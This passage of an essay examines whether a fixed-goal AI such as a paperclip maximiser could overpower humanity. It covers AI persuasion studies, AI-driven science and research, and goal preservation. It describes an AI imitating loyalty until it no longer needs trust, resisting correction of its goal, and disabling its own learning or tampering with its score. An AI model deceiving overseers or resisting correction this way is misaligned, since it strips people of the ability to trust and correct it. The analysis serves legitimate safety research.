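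A second group, Lin and colleagues, had more than 2,300 Americans talk with a chatbot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 election, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris voters almost four points toward him on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Harris one moved Trump voters about 2.3 points toward her. Similar chatbots moved 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles roughly ten points toward a candidate they had liked less. The conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote.

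These experiments didn't compare AI with skilled human persuaders, but *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) did, in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The persuaders who were ordinary members of the public could earn a £10 bonus, and the other human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points |
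|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |

The researchers then let the debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. But its lead disappeared when the researchers limited it to the debaters' message length and writing speed. These limits cut the number of checkable factual claims it made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the human and AI persuaders, the number of claims strongly predicted how far people's opinions moved.

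The AI also raised more money than the canvassers. At the end of a conversation, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with people who had talked about something unrelated, those who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more, and those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the same charity for years.

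So an AI can change people's opinions, and even seem warm, largely by producing relevant claims very quickly. This counts against the idea that a persuader has to share its listeners' values. The same result is weaker evidence that AI understands people deeply, because the tactics that require such understanding added little. The models may also have learned from human writing which facts people find convincing.

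The claims don't have to be true to persuade people. In the 2025 experiments, telling one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts reduced the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people could barely tell which persuaders were making things up. But lying doesn't seem to be an advantage in itself, since telling a model to invent information in the 2025 experiments made it no more persuasive.

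The effects also faded. A month after the first British experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. In September 2026, researchers recontacted the people from the later experiments on political opinions, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on donations.

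Moving someone two points on a survey is far less than persuading her to hand over the keys to a power station. But that shift comes from a single conversation with a stranger, usually lasting about fifteen minutes. Researchers don't yet know whether an AI that talked to people every day would have a larger effect or whether people would get used to it.

### Trust that lasts

An AI that wanted lasting power would need people to rely on it for years, including when doing so was risky. One could object that such reliance depends on trust and shared commitment. People stand by a friend or a cause in hard times partly because they believe others would do the same for them. An agent that cares only about paperclips would abandon people once helping them no longer led to more paperclips, and people would eventually notice.

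There is some evidence for this. Wongkamjan and colleagues describe Cicero's messages as transactional, in contrast to the alliance building of top human players. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero didn't consider how a message might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. People suspected 14.4% of its messages of being lies, twice the rate for messages from other humans. Yet according to an imperfect automatic detector, Cicero broke its word to humans about half as often as they broke theirs to one another.

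Suspicion can weaken persuasion in other settings too. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less effective at talking people out of misconceptions about economics when they believed it was politically biased. But merely telling people that an AI wrote a message hasn't been found to make the message less persuasive, according to Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues.

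The main reply to the objection is that an agent can imitate commitment for as long as doing so serves its goals. Cicero's failure to build relationships is weak evidence against this, because its designers had not made it consider them. An agent that planned years ahead would have a reason to remember favors, admit mistakes and help people even when it gained nothing immediately, just as a selfish player can have good reason to be fair in a repeated trust game.

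People can use Bayes' rule on the AI as well. Suppose they begin with a 50% probability that it is truly loyal and a 50% probability that it is only imitating loyalty. They watch how it behaves when betraying them would bring it some small gain. If an imitator would never give itself away in such situations, good behavior is equally likely either way, and they should still be at 50% after a thousand of them. But suppose they think an imitator would give itself away 1% of the time:

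- After 100 situations with no betrayal: 1 ÷ (1 + 0.99^100) = 73% probability that it is loyal
- After 500 situations with no betrayal: 1 ÷ (1 + 0.99^500) = more than 99%

A long record of good behavior is reassuring only if an imitator of good values would probably have slipped by now. If people overestimate how often an imitator would slip, they will trust a careful one too much. Human imitators tend to slip because they get tired, angry or greedy. It isn't clear that a machine would slip for these reasons, although a less capable one might slip by misjudging what people could see.

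The imitation would also have to last only until the AI no longer needed anyone's trust. People who understood this could rely on the AI for many things but refuse to give it any power they couldn't take back. That would be a serious obstacle, but it would depend on their caution, not on any inability of the AI to understand them. They would have to stay cautious while the AI made itself useful and their competitors trusted their own AIs with more and more.

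The objection also depends more on what an agent cares about than on whether it can judge ends. An AI with a fixed goal of human welfare might be easier to trust than one that could revise its goals, since people wouldn't have to worry about its goal changing. And a reflective AI that wanted power for itself would have to earn people's trust in much the same way as the paperclip agent.

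## Does scientific discovery require judgment about what matters?

An AI that failed to win people's trust might still overpower them with better technology. Two of the tasks on Bostrom's list, amplifying intelligence and inventing new technologies, consist largely of research. Researchers have to decide which problems deserve years of work, which of two theories to build on, and when they have enough evidence to stop testing. If those decisions require a sense of what is worth knowing, an agent that can't judge ends might be a poor scientist.

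### Where judgment enters science

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought much of a scientist's skill was tacit: she can use it but can't fully put it into words. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell." You can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to explain how. Similarly, a good researcher can sense that a problem is promising before she knows whether it has a solution, and she learns to do this mainly by working with people who already can. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi argued that scientists also need intellectual passions, because without them inquiry would spread out into "a desert of trivialities."

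In *The Republic of Science* (1962), Polanyi describes a letter in *Nature* reporting that the pregnancies of various animals, from rabbits to cows, last a whole-number multiple of π days. The figures fitted well, but the letter was a joke. He thought no amount of such data would persuade a modern biologist, whose sense of how nature works makes the idea absurd from the start.

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, wrote about how scientists choose between theories. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), he named five features of a good theory:

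- Accuracy: its predictions agree with observations.
- Consistency: it doesn't contradict itself or other accepted theories.
- Scope: it explains more than the facts that first prompted it.
- Simplicity: it brings order to facts that would otherwise seem unrelated.
- Fruitfulness: it leads to new discoveries.

Scientists who accept all five features can still disagree, because each is vague and they often conflict. When Copernicus put the sun at the center of the planets' orbits in 1543, his system was no more accurate than the old one. It also clashed with the physics of the day, which explained why stones fall by placing the Earth at the center. Simplicity didn't settle the choice either, because calculating a planet's position took about as much work in both systems, while Copernicus needed less machinery to explain roughly why planets sometimes seem to move backward. Kuhn concluded that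 the five features influence a choice as values do, rather than dictating it as rules would.

The philosopher Richard Rudner was concerned with when to stop testing. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) contains an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist has to decide how probable is probable enough.
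3. That depends on how bad it would be to make a mistake.
- Conclusion: Scientists have to make value judgments as part of their work.

We should demand much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that a scientist can simply report how probable the hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do. Rudner had already considered this answer, and thought that a scientist who reports a probability of 95% has still accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 95%.

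### The case against a fixed-goal scientist

None of these philosophers was writing about a machine that wanted to take over the world, but their work suggests an argument against one:

1. Evidence and logic alone don't settle which problems to work on, which theory to prefer or when to stop testing.
2. Human scientists settle these matters partly through their sense of what is worth knowing and which harms are worth avoiding.
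3. Nobody can write that sense down as a complete set of rules, so a designer can't build it into a machine.
4. A machine that can't question its goal can't acquire that sense for itself.
- Conclusion: A machine with a fixed goal will choose poor problems, back the wrong theories and stop testing at the wrong time.

The history of mathematics gives the argument some support. In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), G. H. Hardy took some pride in the uselessness of his work, much of which was in number theory. He studied the subject because he found it beautiful, and a paperclip maker in 1940 would have seen no reason to study it. Number theory later became the basis of much of the encryption that protects payments and private messages.

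Kuhn also thought science benefits when researchers weigh the five values differently, because a few researchers will then develop a new theory before the evidence favors it. If everyone applied the same rule, either nobody would work on the new theory or everybody would abandon the old one too soon. Millions of copies of one AI might have this problem because they might all weigh the values the same way.

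Premise 4 looks like the weakest, because a machine could learn a great deal about what matters to finding the truth, or to reaching its goal, without judging which goals are worth pursuing.

### Choosing an experiment

Scientists can put a number on how much they expect to learn from an experiment. They start by measuring their uncertainty:

uncertainty = −Σ P(h) × log₂ P(h)

Here h is a possible explanation and P(h) is its probability. Uncertainty about which explanation is correct is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. An experiment's expected information gain is the average amount by which it will reduce the uncertainty about h.

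Suppose the paperclip agent's machines keep jamming. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the wire is brittle, a 25% chance that the motor is failing and a 25% chance that the cutter is misaligned. Its uncertainty is 1.5 bits. It can test the wire or the motor conclusively, but it can't test the cutter directly. If the wire turns out to be fine, the motor and the cutter will be equally likely causes, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. If the motor turns out to be fine, the wire will be twice as likely a cause as the cutter, which leaves 0.92 bits.

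- Test the wire: 1.5 − (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1) = 1 bit
- Test the motor: 1.5 − (0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 0.92) = 0.81 bits

The wire test is more informative. The calculation is a clear case of judging evidence. It doesn't involve paperclips, and a doctor could use the same method to choose between two blood tests.

But information isn't always useful. The agent could also gain many bits by counting the bricks in the factory wall. Its goal gives it a reason to prefer some information over other information, and sometimes to choose the less informative experiment. Suppose the wire test takes three hours and the motor test takes one, and the factory loses 1,000 paperclips for every hour the agent spends finding the cause.

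- Wire first: 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5 hours, or 3,500 paperclips lost
- Motor first: 1 + 0.75 × 3 = 3.25 hours, or 3,250 paperclips lost

The agent now tests the motor first. It has decided which question matters more, but only by judging means.

Research without an obvious use can pass the same kind of test. If a study of number theory uses resources that could have made 5,000 paperclips, and has a 1% chance of leading to a method that produces an extra million, it is worth 10,000 paperclips on average, and the agent should fund it. But the 1% is hard to estimate. Nobody in 1940 could have worked out the odds that number theory would one day protect bank payments. An agent could set aside part of its budget based on how often apparently useless research had proved useful in the past, though this wouldn't help it decide which projects to fund. Hardy's sense of beauty may have been a good guide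 to that choice. If so, a machine has a reason to learn to recognize what mathematicians find beautiful, whether or not it enjoys that beauty.

The calculation also assumes that the agent already has a list of possible explanations. If static electricity is jamming the machines and the agent has never thought of it, neither test will reveal the cause. Thinking of it takes something like the skill Polanyi describes, but that skill doesn't seem to involve asking whether paperclips are worth making. A machine can also learn a tacit skill from experience, as AlphaZero did in Go, without a designer putting it into words.

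### Choosing a theory and accepting it

An agent can use Bayes' rule to weigh theories much as it would weigh an inspector's motives. It can reject the claim that pregnancies last a multiple of π days without any passion for biology. Multiples of π are only 3.14 days apart, so every length of time is within 1.6 days of one. For a cow's pregnancy of about 283 days, that is a difference of at most 0.6%, so a close fit is almost no evidence for the claim. Anyone who also starts with a very low probability that π has anything to do with pregnancy will rationally remain unconvinced.

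Kuhn's values can play a similar part. A theory becomes more probable when it makes accurate predictions, and AIXI's rule of giving less weight to longer programs is one exact version of simplicity. A theory with wide scope or many new predictions gives an agent more ways to test and use it. Agents who start with different probabilities, or measure simplicity differently, will still disagree, as Kuhn could point out, but that doesn't mean they disagree about ends. For example, two astronomers who argued about Copernicus may both have wanted only to know how the planets move.

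Kuhn's point about variety is harder to dismiss, though an agent can create some variety on purpose. Suppose it has ten research teams and two theories of how to make stronger wire. It gives the first theory a 70% chance of being right and the second a 30% chance. Each team that works on the right theory has a 50% chance of success.

- All ten teams on the first theory: 0.7 × (1 − 0.5^10) = 70%
- Six on the first, four on the second: 0.7 × (1 − 0.5^6) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.5^4) = 97%

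So the agent has good reason to put four teams to work on a theory that it thinks is probably false. It can't so easily get one of its copies to think of a third theory that none of the others would. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn observed that fundamentally new ideas usually come from people who are very young or new to a field. An AI might need copies with different training to get the same benefit, though they could all still have the same final goal.

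Rudner's argument is the one that a fixed goal answers most directly. Suppose the agent is considering the hypothesis that a cheaper kind of wire won't damage its machines. If it accepts the hypothesis and is wrong, it will lose 9,000 paperclips in repairs. If it rejects the hypothesis and is wrong, it will miss out on 1,000 paperclips. It should accept the hypothesis when the probability p that it is true satisfies this condition:

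p × 1,000 > (1 − p) × 9,000

This holds when p is above 90%. More generally, the threshold is the loss from wrongly accepting the hypothesis divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from wrongly rejecting it. For a new label on the boxes, these losses might be 100 and 400 paperclips, so the threshold would be 20%.

Now suppose that, if the hypothesis is false, the wire will also give off dust that harms the workers' lungs. A human manager might count this harm as equal to losing another 40,000 paperclips, which would raise her threshold to 98%. The agent would still stop testing at 90%. It would be a more dangerous scientist than she is, but no less effective by its own standard, and it would finish sooner.

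Rudner also wanted scientists to ask which value judgments they *ought* to make. The agent can't do this for its final goal, but that looks like a failure to do what it should rather than an inability to find things out.

### What AI had discovered by late 2026

These replies show that the idea of a fixed-goal scientist is coherent. Whether a machine can do difficult science in practice is a separate question, but by the end of 2026 AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

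OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced an AI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture in October 2026. The Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (杨, 2026) explains that, according to the conjecture, waves can come to a very sharp focus only briefly, so at a typical moment they are far less concentrated than at their peak. The mathematician Christopher Sogge posed the conjecture in 1991, and others proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The AI's proof covers every dimension and depends on a new auxiliary equation. OpenAI obtained the proof on October 18 and the next day had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

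So a person had posed the question, and a computer checked the answer. OpenAI then asked outside experts to organize groups to understand the answer.

The following month, Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) solved a decades-old open problem about networks in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects every point with the smallest total length, such as the least cable needed to join a group of towns. Their algorithm finds it without relying on chance, in time proportional to the size of the network. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes them as writing that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI." Here, too, the question was old and people judged the answer, since the three researchers verified, simplified and clarified the result.

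People sometimes choose a problem for reasons that aren't intellectual. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI's researchers heard rumors that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. They then set a new model to work on the others. With about 10,000 agents and millions of dollars' worth of computing, it solved one about the motion of fluids.

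A machine may also need less taste in choosing problems, because it can try so many. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to a model and published results on 372 of them, about 9%, in one day. A mathematician who spent five years on each problem, with a 9% chance of success, would probably never solve one, but the model's average result took the equivalent of three hours' thinking by ChatGPT Pro. This approach won't work where each attempt requires a new particle accelerator. The 4,000 problems also already reflected generations of human opinion about what is worth proving.

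It is hard to tell what goal, if any, the model learned to pursue. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* calls it an internal frontier model and doesn't describe its training objective. OpenAI described another of its models, which disproved a conjecture in geometry, as a general-purpose reasoning model rather than one trained specifically for mathematics. A developer could give a model a very clear fixed goal by rewarding it for each proof that passes a check in Lean, but these announcements don't establish that OpenAI did so. The discoveries therefore show that a machine can judge mathematical evidence superbly, but not that it could have learned to do so without people's writing about which ideas are deep and which are dull.

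### When machines choose the question

Computers have suggested research questions for decades. In the 1980s, the mathematician Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote a program called Graffiti that made conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points and links. One conjecture, which Fan Chung proved in 1988, was that the average number of steps between two points in a connected graph never exceeds the size of the largest group of points with no direct links between them. A later version of Graffiti kept a conjecture only if no graph in its memory contradicted it and if, for at least one of those graphs, it was more precise than every conjecture the program already had. This crude rule for telling interesting conjectures from trivial ones relies only on evidence, but Fajtlowicz chose both the rule and the subject.

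More recent systems work on messier subjects. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) describes a project in which thousands of AI agents analyzed existing data from millions of mouse brain cells in 32 minutes. The agents compared the effects of disrupting various genes with published findings and proposed biological mechanisms for researchers to test. In OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, a study of more than 1,800 scientists, 68% had used ChatGPT to develop research ideas.

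In these cases, AI helped choose the question, but people chose the field and decided which suggestions to follow up. Leech and colleagues also mention an AI-made ranking of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, 90 of which were among OpenAI's results. A language model could produce such a ranking by modeling mathematicians' values and predicting what they would say. If the prediction is good, it will help a machine find deep ideas about as well as its own judgment of what matters would.

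### AI research on AI

AI research is probably the field that matters most for a takeover, because a system that excelled at it could improve its other abilities. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees at Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). They concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and notes that METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

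*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research. Outsiders can't easily check this figure because Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must have sped up researchers' work much more than twofold. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power for training, so doubling the overall pace through methods alone requires them to improve two to three times as fast. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If work and experiments are equally important, the work has to go four to nine times as fast. Good ideas also get harder to find, which brings her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's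 staff informally estimate about twelve times.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks AI deserves less than half of the credit. He uses a model in which progress is proportional to this:

labor^0.55 × computing power for research^0.45

With a fixed amount of computing power, a company would need about 3.5 times as much labor to double its progress. If it also doubled its computing power, it would need only twice as much labor. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers had become more productive would have a strong incentive to buy them more computing power, so some of the acceleration must come from the extra computing power.

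The assessment is about people and AI working together, and it doesn't show that AI chose which ideas to pursue. But it suggests that AI research suits a purely instrumental agent better than most sciences do. The agent can measure a new method by how well the resulting model performs, and deciding which ideas deserve scarce computing power is a judgment about means. Lorica points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which are the easiest to turn into a fixed goal. A machine could make rapid progress on those tasks and still be poor at research where nobody agrees what success would look like.

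### Results without understanding

Many mathematicians think the recent results do not serve the purpose of their subject. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Tao and 24 other Fields medalists accept that AI can solve major problems, but write that solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Until recently, anyone who solved a famous problem almost certainly had new ideas. Others then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas, until students could learn them from a textbook. A solution was therefore a good sign that understanding had grown. The medalists fear that machines will now produce solutions faster than anyone can learn from them.

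There is already some evidence of this. The results that OpenAI published in October included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important statement about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz had worked toward a proof for many years. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026), who is married to Moshkovitz, reports that a computer had checked the proof but that almost nobody understood it yet. Moshkovitz thought it read as though its author were on psychedelics. Henry Yuen makes a similar complaint in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* about another proof, whose most interesting step appears deep in the text with no explanation. He says that the Lean version doesn't help him understand it either. OpenAI itself describes such manuscripts as "raw research data."

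Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding. But in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he argues that what counts as understanding changes over time. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, and no single mathematician can fully absorb it. It may also take a community to interpret what an AI produces.

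An agent that wants power can often manage with results alone. A method for breaking a code works whether or not anyone finds it illuminating. But some results are of little use without further ideas. In October, OpenAI also announced that its system had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how slow any method for solving certain logical problems must be. This means faster methods are possible, but as noted in the Chinese report, researchers still have a lot of work to do before they have practical ones. An agent in that position needs to know why the proof works so that it can apply the idea elsewhere.

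The medalists' idea of understanding combines having ideas that lead to further discoveries with people sharing, teaching and enjoying those ideas. Power requires the first much more than the second, because an AI could keep its best ideas in a form that only its copies can use and build on. Researchers could test whether current systems have the first kind of understanding by checking whether they reuse ideas from their earlier proofs to solve quite different problems.

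Such an AI might even benefit if people no longer understand its discoveries. People who can check its results but can't follow the reasoning will find it harder to foresee how the AI could use those results.

### Science without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has proposed separating science from the pursuit of goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe a "Scientist AI" that would try to understand the world without trying to change it. One main part would generate theories to explain the data, and the other would use these theories to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer. Bengio and colleagues argue that such a system could also design good experiments, since it can predict what each one is likely to reveal. It could also model people and other agents without being an agent itself.

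Much of the design aims to keep the system from acquiring goals. A system that predicts an election, for example, might make its prediction come true by influencing the result. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking it what would happen if it didn't exist or had no effect on the world. They also want to train it toward an objective with only one best solution, the correct probabilities given the data, so that more computing power would bring it closer to the truth without giving it new opportunities to scheme.

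If a Scientist AI worked, it would be strong evidence against the argument from Polanyi, Kuhn and Rudner. It would have no ends, so it couldn't judge them, yet it would still compare theories and choose informative experiments. But it remains a proposal, and people would still make some of the decisions those philosophers emphasized. People would ask the questions, and when they used the system to check whether another AI's plan was safe, it would estimate the probability of harm and they would decide how much risk to accept. Jeffrey proposed essentially the same division of labor in his reply to Rudner.

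Making those remaining decisions doesn't require the ability to judge ends. The paperclip agent could ask a Scientist AI which alloys make the best wire, or how a government would respond to a blackout, and decide whether an answer was certain enough to act on by considering how much a mistake would set back its own goal. Bengio and colleagues propose their design as a safer alternative to agents with goals, but its safety depends on keeping such agents from using it.

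## Would an agent that examined its final goal have reason to keep it?

Suppose Müller and Cannon are right that any AI able to overpower humanity could also judge its ends. This ability would make people safer only if such an AI tended to give up a destructive goal after examining it. Many writers on AI risk instead expect an intelligent agent to protect its final goal from change, for much the same reason that it would protect its power supply.

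### The argument for keeping a goal

Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would have a drive to preserve its goals. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity. The reasoning is short:

1. An agent is more likely to achieve its final goal if it still has that goal in the future.
2. An agent has an instrumental reason to do what makes its final goal more likely to be achieved.
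- Conclusion: An agent has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to its final goal.

If the paperclip agent came to want cakes instead, it would bake cakes, and there would be far fewer paperclips. It can foresee this while it still wants paperclips, so it has a reason to stop the change.

The argument covers only final goals, since an agent has to keep revising its instrumental goals as it learns. Bostrom thinks that keeping its final goal may matter even more to a software agent than surviving, because it can make exact copies of itself. If a copy would make just as many paperclips, the agent loses nothing when someone deletes the original, but it would lose a great deal if it survived and its goal changed to baking. Gallow, who is skeptical about other goals that powerful agents supposedly share, also finds that instrumental rationality gives an agent some bias toward preserving its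 desires.

People seem to be less careful with their goals. A woman who decides to have a child may expect to love the child for its own sake, even if she doesn't much like children now. Bostrom suggests that she may already want to become the kind of person who loves a child, in which case she serves one final goal by gaining another. He also thinks people let their values drift partly because they don't know exactly what those values are. The same could be true of a machine that acquired its goal through training, since it would have trouble guarding a goal that neither it nor its developers could describe.

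### Häggström's four possibilities

Häggström considers whether each of the four possibilities that Müller and Cannon raised would be true of a superintelligence:

| Possibility | Häggström's answer | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| It can't reflect on its final goal | No | By definition, it can do any thinking that humans can |
| It can reflect on its goal but doesn't | Probably not always | Reflection can be useful, but how often it happens may depend on the design |
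| It reflects but never revises its goal | Nearly true | It would judge any new goal by the old one |
| It revises its goal but doesn't act on the new one | No | An AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve |

His case for the third possibility concerns the standard an agent would use to compare goals. Suppose something prompts the paperclip agent to wonder whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a standard to decide, and because it hasn't changed its goal yet, that standard is still the number of paperclips. Keeping its goal will usually lead to more of them.

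But an agent that reasons like this judges only the means to its goal, not whether paperclips are worth making. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent machine couldn't notice that preserving ecosystems was better by some more fundamental measure. Häggström answered that a machine that switched for this reason would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal, and then pursuing that.

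Häggström later admits that this answer is a bit circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable final goal like making paperclips. The answer also makes the claim that agents keep their final goals hard to refute, because whenever an agent gave up a goal, we could say that the goal hadn't been final. And it doesn't help engineers predict what a machine will do. Engineers who had watched a machine make only paperclips for ten years still couldn't tell whether it wanted to make them forever or only until it found something better.

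Häggström compares the paperclip maker's dedication to that of a heroin addict who robs his mother to buy his next dose. The comparison may help his opponents more than it helps him, because many addicts wish they didn't want the drug and would gladly take a pill that ended the craving. Bostrom allows that a machine might also have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate, which would give it a reason to change the others.

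### Valuing the future by one goal or by several

Whether an agent keeps its goal depends on how it evaluates a future in which its goal is different. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes this mathematically. At each step, the agent in its model chooses both an action in the world and the utility function it will use at the next step. It can keep its goal by choosing the same utility function again.

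Suppose the paperclip agent has ten days left and can make 100 paperclips a day. It could instead switch immediately to the goal of collecting pebbles. Pebbles are so easy to find that it would score 500 points a day by its new goal, but it would make no more paperclips.

One way to choose is to value all ten days by the goal it has now:

- Keep its goal: 10 × 100 = 1,000
- Switch: 10 × 0 = 0

Another is to value each day by the goal it will have on that day:

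- Keep its goal: 10 × 100 = 1,000
- Switch: 10 × 500 = 5,000

Everitt and colleagues call the first kind of agent realistic and the second hedonistic. The realistic agent keeps making paperclips, while the hedonistic one becomes a pebble collector. With u₀ for the agent's goal when it decides and uₖ for its goal on day k, the two rules are:

realistic value = Σ γ^(k−1) × u₀(day k)

hedonistic value = Σ γ^(k−1) × uₖ(day k)

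Here γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later days count for less. If γ is 0.9, keeping the goal is worth about 651 to either agent. Switching is still worth nothing to the realistic agent and about 3,257 to the hedonistic one, so neither changes its choice.

A third kind of agent, which Everitt and colleagues call ignorant, judges the future by its current goal but overlooks how switching goals would change its later actions. It expects to make 1,000 paperclips whether or not it switches, so it is indifferent between the two. Such an agent might damage its goal by accident, as a Mars rover might break its computer by driving into a rock.

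Everitt and colleagues also give the example of an AI that plays chess through a text interface. It finds a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always gives the highest score. They prove that making a change like this is optimal for a hedonistic agent. A realistic agent wouldn't make it, because its future self would give losing the same score as winning and would win fewer games.

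The paper's main theorem is that a realistic agent will only turn itself into agents that serve its original goal equally well. The proof considers one change at a time. Suppose the paperclip agent considers handing over to a new version that would waste one of the ten days. That version would make only 900 paperclips, so the agent rejects it. Any version it accepts must therefore be as good at making paperclips as the agent is, and will reject bad successors for the same reason. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

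The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each change to itself would do. It also doesn't rule out the chess player tampering with the program that reports its victories, since that would leave its utility function unchanged. Everitt and colleagues themselves call it nearly tautological that a realistic agent performs well by the standard of its original goal, because that goal is what it maximizes.

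The mathematics therefore doesn't show that intelligence alone makes an agent keep its goal. Realistic and hedonistic agents could be equally good at predicting the future. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* explains that the argument for an unchanging goal applies to an agent that aims only to maximize its utility function and is intelligent enough to foresee which actions would alter that function. Everitt and colleagues warn that a system built to maximize its score at each moment, as in reinforcement learning, may have an incentive to change its goal.

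This isn't very reassuring, because the hedonistic agent chooses an easier goal, not a better one. Once every situation gives it a perfect score, it might not care whether anyone switches it off. But it might instead care only about surviving to enjoy its scores, and Everitt and colleagues think such an agent could be hard to stop.

A realistic agent causes different problems. If its designers made a mistake in its goal, it will resist their attempts to correct the mistake. It may also resist learning a better goal. Suppose engineers build a machine that wants paperclips but is supposed to update its goal as it learns what people want. If it expects to discover that people want staples, it has a reason to turn off its own learning.

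### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goal. They distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to an end) from ends-rationality (choosing ends for reasons). The usual argument for goal preservation relies only on means-rationality, so it must show that an agent that gives up its goal fails to take a required means to a goal it has. It can't assume that giving up a goal is a mistake because the goal was worthwhile.

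They argue that abandoning a goal never involves failing to take the means to a goal the agent still has. In one of their examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. She abandons the goal on Monday night and turns down a friend's cake on Tuesday. She did nothing wrong before Monday night, since nobody had offered her any cake. By Tuesday, eating cake is no longer her goal, so she isn't failing to take the means to it.

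In another example, simplified here, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She paints all day, doesn't press the button, and wakes up with no wish to finish. According to Southan and colleagues, she hasn't been instrumentally irrational on either day.

The argument gets some support from the way philosophers usually describe instrumental rationality. Ferrero (2012), in *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*, observes that the standard examples concern attitudes a person has at the same time. If you intend to catch a train and believe you must leave now to catch it, you ought to intend to leave now. It is less clear whether rationality also requires your attitudes on Tuesday to fit the ones you had on Monday.

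One objection is that Marian is being irrational when she decides not to press the button. At that moment she still wants a blue wall and knows she won't get one unless she presses the button. Throwing away the second day's paint while she still wanted to finish would clearly have been irrational, and letting her goal lapse seems no different.

Southan and colleagues accept that it is normally irrational to make sure that you will later lack the means to your goal, but they make an exception for giving up the goal itself. If Marian had no paint, she would fail at something she was still trying to do, whereas giving up the goal would never make her fail at a goal she had at the time.

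But failing to reach a goal doesn't make someone instrumentally irrational, since the failure may be bad luck. Marian's mistake, if she makes one, is to reject a means that she knows is necessary while she still has the goal. She does this on the first day, so the objection doesn't need a rule that connects her attitudes on different days. It also doesn't matter that the second day's painting hasn't begun. In *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*, Brunero argues that someone can be instrumentally irrational about an intention before doing anything to carry it out.

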